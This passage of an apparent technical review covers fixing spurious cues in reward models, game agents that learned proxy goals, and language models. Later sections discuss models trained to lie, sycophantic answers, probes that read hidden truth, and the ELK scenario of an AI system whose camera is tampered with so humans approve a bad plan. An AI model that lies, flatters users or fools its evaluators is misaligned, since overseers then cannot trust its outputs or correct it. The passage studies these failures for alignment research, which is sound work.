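A made-up example shows how such a shift can happen. Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 in the original model's answers, and a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedges. The reward model gives each a weight of 1, and β = 1. If the two features are normally distributed, optimization changes their averages by

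change in length = w_length − 0.5 w_confidence

change in confidence = w_confidence − 0.5 w_length

Both averages rise by 0.5. If a correction sets the weight on length to zero, average length instead falls by 0.5 and average confidence rises by 1. Confidence rises twice as much, even though its weight is the same, because the reward for length no longer lowers it. If the two features were uncorrelated in the original model's answers, confidence would rise by 1 with or without the correction.

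The effect of a correction thus depends on the language model that trains against it. Lamparth and colleagues proved that researchers cannot use any score computed on a fixed set of answers to reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if they know the true quality of every answer. Their proof describes four language models for which the same correction gives identical benchmark results but different outcomes after training. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers have to examine answers from models optimized with and without the correction, and measure biases other than the one they targeted. The paper surveyed 30 published methods and found none with all of this evidence.

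The method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the effect of length from the average reward of answers of similar length, and subtracts it. A re-examination found that, across all answers to a set of open-ended prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models penalized length after the correction. For three of them, the correlation among answers to the same prompt was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, one model's best-of-64 accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

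*BiasReducer* meets some of these requirements, since its training experiments measured quality, verbosity and sycophancy. Its main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the measures that got worse under the length penalty.

### Length is partly a legitimate signal

An answer's length can be relevant to the intended task, unlike the background in a bird photograph. A longer answer may contain a necessary step, an example or a warning, and people may prefer it for that reason. Fein and colleagues cite work that separates the effect of length into how desirable an answer is and how much information it contains.

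Removing all of a reward model's sensitivity to length can also remove information about quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied the strength of a debiasing term in the training objective. A moderate setting greatly reduced the correlation with length and gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Stronger settings reduced the correlation further, but accuracy dropped significantly.

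Confidence is similar, since a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model favoured and the correctness of its choices. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half of the signal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

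Length can also be related to other biases, such as sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers in such cases.

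### Fitting a new last layer on balanced pairs

A direct test of DFR on a reward model would fit the new last layer on pairs of answers in which the cue points to the better one half the time. A literature search found no such test, so the idea that DFR would work on reward models is an inference from results on classifiers.

The edits to the last layer give some support to the idea that retraining it would help. They raised accuracy on misleading pairs by many points without changing the features, so the features must contain information that the original last layer used poorly. Retraining could achieve more than these edits because it can also increase the weight on features that indicate quality.

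*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested length-balanced data, but with newly trained reward models instead of a retrained last layer. At each size of length difference, the longer answer was preferred in half of the pairs and the shorter answer in the other half. Balancing the data usually weakened the correlation between length and reward, but it also lowered accuracy. The correlation stayed strong on one dataset. On another, it fell while accuracy stayed above chance, which suggests that reward models can learn features that don't depend on length.

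Reward models raise several complications that Waterbirds doesn't. A reward model can rely on many cues at once, and balancing all seven properties in *BiasReducer* would take 128 groups even if each had only two values. The labels are also less certain, because the people who compare answers may be swayed by a confident tone, and a new last layer fitted on their choices can then learn the same preference. Optimization also changes the answers that the reward model has to score, so a last layer that works on the retraining pairs may need refitting on the optimized model's answers.

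## Agents that learned the wrong goal

While a reward model outputs a score, a game-playing agent's network usually outputs actions. Retraining the last layer changes what the agent does in each situation, but may not change its goal. The best-studied example of an agent that learned the wrong goal is the CoinRun agent mentioned at the start.

### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the agent is rewarded only for collecting a single coin. The agent starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with enemies and other obstacles in between. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels.

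In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, reaching the end had always meant reaching the coin, so both goals earned the same reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%, so most of the coins the agent collected were probably just in its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference comes from the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than one that treats the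 coin as invisible, so seeing the coin may have had some influence.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images are exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, yet models trained the standard way still rely heavily on the background. Shah and colleagues found that modest variation in the coin's position can be enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

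Other games need more variation. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Two outputs with different proxies

These agents have two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's actions to reinforce. In the CoinRun agents, both outputs use the same convolutional network.

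Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

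Repairing one output may therefore leave the other unchanged. After training, the agent chooses its actions using only the actor, so replacing the critic's last layer would change the critic's estimates but not the agent's behaviour. The new layer could affect the actor only through further training.

The features can also differ when each output has its own network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. With separate networks, the actor's features carried more information about which action led from one moment to the next, and the critic's carried less. Finding that the critic's features encode the coin would therefore be weak evidence that the actor's do.

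### What a policy's last layer contains

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. If its last layer is linear, it gives each action a its own list of weights:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(w_a · h(s))

Here s is the agent's observation and h(s) is the list of features. The weights determine how strongly each feature favours each action, such as moving right or jumping. None of them has to represent how much the agent values a coin.

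The behaviour "run to the end" could consist of a strong preference for moving right almost everywhere, with adjustments for enemies and gaps. The last layer would then have no "end of the level" weight to reduce or "coin" weight to increase. Even a feature that detects coins might not help much, because if a new last layer linked it to moving left, the agent would move left whenever it saw a coin, even one on its right.

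A made-up maze shows the difficulty more exactly. Let c be +1 if the cheese is above the agent and −1 if it is below. Let q be +1 if the direct path is open and −1 if a wall forces the agent to start in the opposite direction. The agent should go up when cq = +1 and down when cq = −1. A linear layer that has only c and q would go up when

w_c c + w_q q + b > 0

Adding the conditions for the two cases where the agent should go up, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), gives 2b > 0. Adding the conditions for the two cases where it should go down gives 2b < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both, although the features contain all the information needed to choose the direction. An earlier layer therefore has to combine the position of the cheese with the layout of the maze.

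Retraining the last layer could therefore fix the CoinRun agent only if its earlier layers already compute something close to "the next step towards the coin". The agent had little incentive to learn how to turn back for a coin, because in training the coin was always at the right end.

### Whether the features represent the coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied whether a CoinRun agent could avoid this failure by asking for help. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. A third policy, the helper, chose between the first agent's action and the expert's at each step.

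They trained two helpers directly on the levels with moved coins. One received the raw game image, and the other received only the features from the first agent's penultimate layer, just before the output. The table shows how often each helper requested the expert's action.

| What the helper saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's penultimate features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

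The helper that received the raw image consistently requested help when the coin was in the middle of the level. The helper that received the agent's features seemed to request it near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. They also tried an anomaly detector on the same features, and its requests showed no correlation with the coin being in the middle of the level.

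This evidence is indirect. The helpers learned whatever strategy brought the most reward, and many of the moved coins lay on ledges, so asking for help near ledges worked well. Also using information about the coin might have added little reward, even if the features contained that information. The anomaly detector could also have missed a coin signal that was small compared with other variation in the features.

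A probe would test the inference more directly, but Trinh and colleagues did not run one. Researchers could record the features for pairs of images that differ only in the coin, then fit a linear layer to predict whether the coin is present and in which direction it lies. They would also need to probe an untrained network for comparison.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a coin detector in the third of five convolutional layers of an agent trained on the original CoinRun. Coins usually raised the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of success. In one case, the network apparently misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%.

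In this network, a single linear layer computes both the critic's estimate and the scores for the nine actions from the same 512 features. A coin signal in the third layer can change the estimate only by changing some of those features, so at least some trace of the coin reached the last layer in ordinary levels.

That trace may not be enough for a repair. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every ordinary level, and Hilton and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the estimate. They also found it much harder to interpret the later layers, where features seemed to mix several objects. A signal for "coin beside the end wall" would be of little use to an agent looking for a coin on a ledge. The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied also had a different architecture from those that Langosco and Trinh studied.

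The same researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards. They removed one direction from the features of the third layer, much as the linear corrections for reward models removed a direction just before the output. Removing the direction for buzzsaws raised the share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was 32.2%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. The edit shows that a change in the middle of a network can be precise, but it removed an ability and did not give the agent a new goal.

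### A maze agent that tracks the cheese

The evidence is clearer for a maze agent from Langosco's study. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. Afterwards, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels about halfway through the agent's network that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze.

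Mini and colleagues tested whether the network used these 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. They then checked the agent's most likely action at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged. This action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They could often redirect the agent toward a chosen location by setting a single activation there, out of 32,768, to a high value. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably tracked the cheese in other ways too.

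This agent could pursue either goal, and which one it pursued depended on the maze. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths diverged, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. A repair would therefore have to make the agent give the cheese more weight when it is far away. The useful signal was halfway through the network, and the later layers turned it into a route, so a new last layer could use only as much of the signal as those layers passed on.

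### Retraining only the heads

No published experiment seems to have retrained only the last layer of a misgeneralizing agent. The closest is *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (Arnold and Sha, 2023), which tested frozen features on new versions of a simple game where the agent moves right and has to jump over one obstacle. The 140 versions differ only in where the obstacle is, and the researchers used half of them for pretraining and half for the new task.

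They froze the four-layer feature extractor and trained new actor and critic heads by reinforcement learning. This worked worse than training a network from scratch, while fine-tuning every layer worked well. Yet the frozen features contained all the necessary information. A linear model predicted the correct action from them with 100% accuracy, and predicted the distance to the obstacle with a mean squared error of 0.94, which is small enough to time the jump.

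Arnold and Sha attribute the failure to how the features were arranged. They compared each situation with its five nearest neighbours in feature space. With frozen features, 91.4% of these neighbours required the same action, compared with 98.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned features made it easier to tell when to jump and were less sensitive to small rotations of the image.

The perfect linear probe suggests another explanation, that a good last layer existed but reinforcement learning didn't find it in the available training. Fitting the heads directly to the correct actions, as DFR fits a classifier to correct labels, might have worked much better. For CoinRun, an expert like the one in Trinh's study could supply those actions. Even then, a small error could take the agent into situations that the retraining data didn't cover, which can't happen to a classifier that labels one photograph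 at a time.

This agent had not learned a proxy goal, so its failure is not direct evidence about CoinRun. Freezing the features did work well in a more complex task, navigating realistic indoor scenes with a network pretrained on ImageNet. But the jumping game shows that a successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful repair, even when the task has barely changed.

### Agents whose last layer does contain the goal

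Some agents have a last layer that represents the goal explicitly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features φ of each step:

r = φ · w

The value of an action is the total reward expected after it, with later rewards counting for less. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value is too:

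Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ are the expected future totals of φ, discounted in the same way. They predict what will happen, and w sets how much each event is worth.

Suppose an agent has one feature for collecting a coin and one for reaching the end. The coin is one step to the left, and the end is three steps to the right. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, and after its first action the agent always runs right. If it first moves left, it gets the coin at once and reaches the end four steps later, so ψ = (1, 0.9⁴) ≈ (1, 0.66). If it first moves right, it misses the coin and reaches the end two steps after that move, so ψ = (0, 0.9²) = (0, 0.81).

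Changing the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) changes the agent's goal without changing any of the predictions. With the original weights, moving right is worth 0.81 and moving left is worth 0.66, so the agent runs to the end. With the new weights, moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, so it collects the coin.

New weights can't always help, because the predictions assume a particular policy. If the coin were three steps to the left, an agent that always runs right after its first action would never reach it. The coin feature would be 0 for both actions, so no weights could help. Barreto and colleagues instead learn predictions for several policies and choose the action with the highest value under any of them. They proved that, if the predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the set. At least one policy in the set must still be able to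 reach the coin.

The features must also include the coin, and the reward must be a weighted sum of them, which *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) describes as a practical limitation. The choice of data matters too, because the coin is at the end of ordinary CoinRun levels, so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the rewards equally well. Distinguishing them would require levels where the coin has been moved.

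The CoinRun agents don't have this structure, because nothing in their training made the features predict future coins. Researchers who want to be able to change an agent's goal later through its last layer would probably have to design the agent for that from the start.

### Changing every layer with better levels

The alternative is to train the whole network on levels that separate the true goal from the proxy. Such levels may be rare, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find them. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

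regret(π, level) = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

Standard training maximizes the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this agent, even though its regret on those levels may be close to 1.

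In minimax regret training, an adversary selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. This resembles group DRO but doesn't need group labels. The adversary uses regret because one that looked for low returns could keep choosing impossible levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return on the new levels. The proof assumes the agent can observe everything about the level.

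Experiments tested the idea in three small grid worlds, where the share of training levels that separated the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share at which standard training learned the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, usually in a corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese, usually on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

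Regret-based methods often worked with smaller shares. In the first task, all of them learned the true goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The best method also created new levels by making small edits to difficult ones, and it used the exact best return for each level. It worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, and it could work at zero if its edits could create levels that separated the goals.

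In most real tasks nobody knows the best possible return, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved so far on each level. This estimate was unreliable in the task with keys and chests, where the editing method did worse than standard training when it used the estimate. The method also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels. These experiments trained new agents from the start, so they show how to prevent a proxy goal rather than how to remove one.

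Armstrong and colleagues continued training an existing CoinRun agent. Their proprietary algorithm compared the training levels with 50 unlabelled levels in which the coin had been moved, and proposed two possible rewards, roughly "get the coin" and "reach the right end". After a person chose the first, the agent trained on that estimated reward for 100,000 steps and collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. Without the person's choice, the agent pursued both rewards and collected the coin in 65.4%. Performance improved, but even with the person's choice the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of test levels. The paper doesn't specify which layers changed.

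Further training can also leave an old goal in place. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach another. Afterwards, they gave each agent pairs of objects to choose between. The agents still tended to pursue features of the first object, even when the second stage had not rewarded those features.

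Their model of this process gives each feature a value. Each stage of training raises the total value of its goal to a fixed level, and in the simplest version it changes only the values of that goal's own features. Suppose the level is 1 and the first goal is a red cross, so red and cross each get 0.5. The second goal is a black cross, which starts at 0.5 because of its shape. Training splits the missing 0.5 equally between black and cross, raising black to 0.25 and cross to 0.75. Red keeps its 0.5, so the agent now prefers red to black even though the second stage rewarded only black crosses.

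The model predicted the agents' choices better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

If the model is right, retraining needs levels where the agent can still follow the old proxy but gets no reward for it. CoinRun levels with a moved coin meet this requirement, because the agent can still run to the end but gets no reward there.

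## Language models whose behaviour is not set by one layer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer is linear, so researchers could refit it and freeze the other layers, but it serves a different purpose from a classifier's last layer.

### The output matrix

At each position, the earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of features h, the final state. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary:

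z = W h

P(token k comes next) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The model picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a new h and applies the same matrix W again. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, W is often also the table that turns input tokens into numbers. Refitting W in such a model would change those numbers as well as the output probabilities, unless the developers first made separate copies of W for input and output.

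A head that scores whole answers, like a reward model's, is much simpler than a language model's output matrix. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) replaces the output matrix of small language models with a single list of weights (1,024 for Qwen3-0.6B) and applies it once, at the end of each candidate answer. Even a small language model with 512 features and a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens has an output matrix of about 8.4 million weights.

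A bigger obstacle than size is that a language model has no output for "agrees with the user's mistake". In a bird classifier, DFR can reduce the weight that the background has in the "waterbird" output. The language model's last layer has a row for "Yes", but the model also needs that row to confirm a correct sum, and it can express agreement in many other words. Its own outputs could also lead to states that were not in the retraining data, as with a game-playing agent.

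The earlier layers also shape the state that W receives. Suppose that one of them replaces the correct answer to a yes-or-no question with the user's answer whenever the two differ. If the final state contains only the planned answer and a signal for whether a replacement took place, the correct answer is the planned one when there was no replacement and its opposite when there was. No linear layer can compute the correct answer from these two features, for the same reason as in the maze example. A new matrix could help only if the final state also contained the correct answer as a separate feature.

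It sometimes seems to survive. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, corrected some unwanted behaviour by editing only the output matrix. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and computed the difference between the final states for each pair. They then found the few directions in which these differences varied most. With those directions as the columns of V, the edited matrix is

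W_new = W (I − α V Vᵀ)

This edit resembles the edits to reward models, except that it changes all token scores at once. He and colleagues applied it only at selected positions. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the edit.

| Model | Deciding whether to use a tool | Deciding whether to refuse | Keeping to the facts when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 → 66.1 | 60.6 → 71.6 | 37.8 → 47.1 |
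| Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 → 54.9 | 65.7 → 70.3 | 25.3 → 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 → 67.0 | 85.1 → 86.9 | 42.7 → 49.4 |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, but the edited models still answered more than half of the factual questions incorrectly. The users in that test are always wrong, so it can't show whether the edited models also reject correct suggestions, as some of the edited reward models did.

Fine-tuning seems to make many of its changes before the output matrix. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) examined where language models store facts learned in fine-tuning, and found the same pattern whether it used the pretrained or the fine-tuned output matrix.

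### Outputs change before features do

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly fine-tuning changes a model's outputs and the features behind them. They used an artificial language of 16-token sequences. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and at each of four levels a rule replaces every symbol with a pair of symbols. The main experiment used 24 symbols, each with six interchangeable rules at every level.

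The researchers trained a small transformer on this language. They then deleted half of each symbol's rules and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules. Nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the deleted rules.

They tracked the share of deleted rules in the model's generated text. They also replaced a rule in the model's input with a deleted equivalent and measured how similar the final features stayed. The share of deleted rules soon fell from about half to almost zero, but the features stayed nearly the same under the replacement for orders of magnitude more training steps. During that interval, the model hardly ever generated the deleted rules, yet its predictions after inputs containing them stayed close to the best possible.

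The two changes depend differently on the learning rate η. The optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by roughly η per step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second.

In the experiments, the time until the deleted rules disappeared from the output was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the features changed was proportional to 1/η². With a tenth of the learning rate, the first change took ten times as long and the second a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues conclude that a consistent training signal changes the output, while the features decay through accumulated noise.

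A further test supports this. Removing the training pressure on tokens that were already very unlikely stopped the fall in the share of deleted rules, but the features decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay.

To explain the fast change, Luo and colleagues analysed a linear layer on fixed features. Its first training step changes each token's score in proportion to

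p_new(token | context) − p_old(token | context)

When three of six rules remain, the probability of a token that depends on a kept rule rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of one that depends on a deleted rule falls from 1/6 to 0. The difference is smaller at higher levels, where more rules separate the context from the next token. The theory predicts that the time to suppress level ℓ grows as the number of kept rules to the power ℓ/2. With three kept rules, the top level should take about five times as long as the bottom one, and the measured times fit this scaling.

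However, the comparison with fixed features held only for the lowest level, pairs of neighbouring tokens. A version of the network trained so that its output was a linear function of its weight changes suppressed the lowest level on time but was slower than the real network at the higher ones. This version could adjust the weights of every layer, so retraining only the last layer would have allowed even less freedom. Reweighting existing features may be enough to change which word follows another, but changing larger structures seems to require some change to earlier layers.

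The same order of events appeared in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from its output well before 100 steps. To test whether the model still represented French, they compared its features for real sentences with its features for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of features became much more alike only after about 100 steps.

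The researchers also retrained the model on both languages. If it had trained on only English for 100 steps, it recovered its French almost immediately. If it had done so for 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. The results were similar for English and Turkish. In two larger models for writing code, fine-tuned to use one formatting style, the separation appeared only in some cases.

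If a short round of fine-tuning stops an unwanted behaviour, the features that supported it are probably still there, and a little more training may bring the behaviour back. Unusual prompts may also restore it. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other prompts recovered suppressed abilities, but in their own artificial language, an input full of deleted rules did not make the model write those rules again. A lower learning rate preserves more of the old features because the noise has moved the weights less by the time the output changes.

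Features that a repair needs can survive in the same way. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests on four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to later versions of those models. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' area under the ROC curve (AUROC) never fell by more than 0.015. The probes also relied on a spurious cue, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

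### Reading the truth from a model that answers falsely

Some fine-tuned models still represent the correct answer when they give a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, Bob judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for negation words, the spurious cue from MultiNLI.

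The researchers fitted linear probes on the models' features for Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth each probe closed:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are AUROC values. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, which compared the features after a "true" answer with those after a "false" one, recovered 89% of the gap.

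In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87. For the negation task, the share of the gap recovered was 86%. These models had learned to answer from the cue but still contained the information needed to answer correctly.

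Probes on the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer instead. The last layers still contained the correct answer, since when Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe there on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it did almost as well as on Alice's. But on Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so training on them can't determine which of the two a probe will learn.

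*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a last-layer probe that failed badly on a new kind of conversation. In a simple game, a model sees a secret bit (0 or 1) and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Reinforcement learning had taught one version of Gemma-2-9B to lie to every rival. A last-layer probe fitted only on this model's conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on its conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every case the wrong way round. The probe had learned to predict the answer the game called for, which matched the secret bit only in conversations with allies.

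A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same features. It had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance, but the result closely resembles that of retraining a bird classifier with and without exceptions. The bit also appears in the prompt, so this probe may have read a stored copy. When other models had to compute the bit from a comparison, probes fitted on both kinds of conversation still recovered it, but only in deeper layers.

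Other recent work also finds that a probe's training data limit what it detects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Training on all the types together solved this. Researchers have also tried other ways of extracting hidden knowledge. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both from the model's internal features and by questioning it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of fitting a separate probe.

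### A correct readout does not correct the model

A probe computes a score u · h from the features h, but the model still computes W h, so adding the probe does not change the model's text. The probe can, however, warn people about an answer or replace the answer to a yes-or-no question. Correcting the text itself requires using the probe's information to change the output matrix W or the computation that comes before it.

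In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a large gap between what a probe can read and what a model writes. They gave eight language models the coordinates of lines, circles and other shapes from engineering drawings, and asked them to name the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. The score, macro-F1, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the options. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.125.

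Linear probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, but the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. One model chose the same relation 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preference for particular words raised the answers' scores to only 0.14–0.38.

A probe with thousands of labelled examples can itself learn part of the task, so the probes' success does not mean that the models had already computed the relations. A nonlinear classifier given only the raw coordinates reached about 0.70, and probes on untrained networks scored around 0.5.

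Liang and colleagues then tried to use the information to control the models. They computed the average difference in features between two relations and added it to the features of individual examples. This changed the answer to the intended relation in at most 7% of cases, no more reliably than adding random directions. In contrast, fine-tuning small additions to the weights throughout the network on only 400 examples raised three models' scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. A probe fitted on the same examples scored 0.61–0.63. The fine-tuning could have changed the features as well as how the models used them, so its success doesn't show that a new output matrix would have been enough.

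Jayabahu similarly found that the best direction for reading the truth was poor at changing behaviour. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the perfect probe's direction to the features made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma that lied because its prompt told it to, the same direction affected the answers less than the misleading probe's direction did.

He and colleagues changed behaviour using directions from the final state, so the gap isn't universal. However, they chose those directions from differences between good and bad answers, and tuned the strength of the edit by its effect on the behaviour.

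### When the labels follow human judgment

Even a readout meant only for monitoring needs correct labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case where people can't supply them. An AI system guarding a diamond predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. They would also approve a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, because that video would look good too.

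The system's prediction has to take the tampering into account, so its features should contain the information that the diamond is gone. The proposal is to add a second head, called the reporter, that uses those features to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly when they can't tell what happened.

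Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator reads from the features whether the diamond is there, and the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 980, so training favours the simulator. If the people keep only cases they judge correctly, both reporters match every label.

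In the terms used for classifiers, human judgment is the spurious cue and the truth is the core feature, and the cue matches the label in every training example. DFR would call for exceptions, which here means cases that people would misjudge but that still have correct labels. Christiano and colleagues discuss three ways to get them and describe how each could fail:

- A person operates the security system, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. The reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer, who notices every trick a human might think of but none that depends on physics unknown to people.
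- AI assistants help people understand more of what the system knows. Training may still discover facts more cheaply than any process that also explains them, and the reporter could then simulate the best-informed human.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model may have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they couldn't use it to label anything.

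These are worst-case arguments. They describe reporters that training could produce, without estimating how likely it is to produce them.

Another option is to reward the translator for a property that the simulator lacks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one such proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A simulator could also earn this reward by using the internal state to pick at random among answers a person would find plausible.

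Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems and linked it to goal misgeneralization. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that training simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a model, provided that the training process does not favour some models over others that perform equally well.

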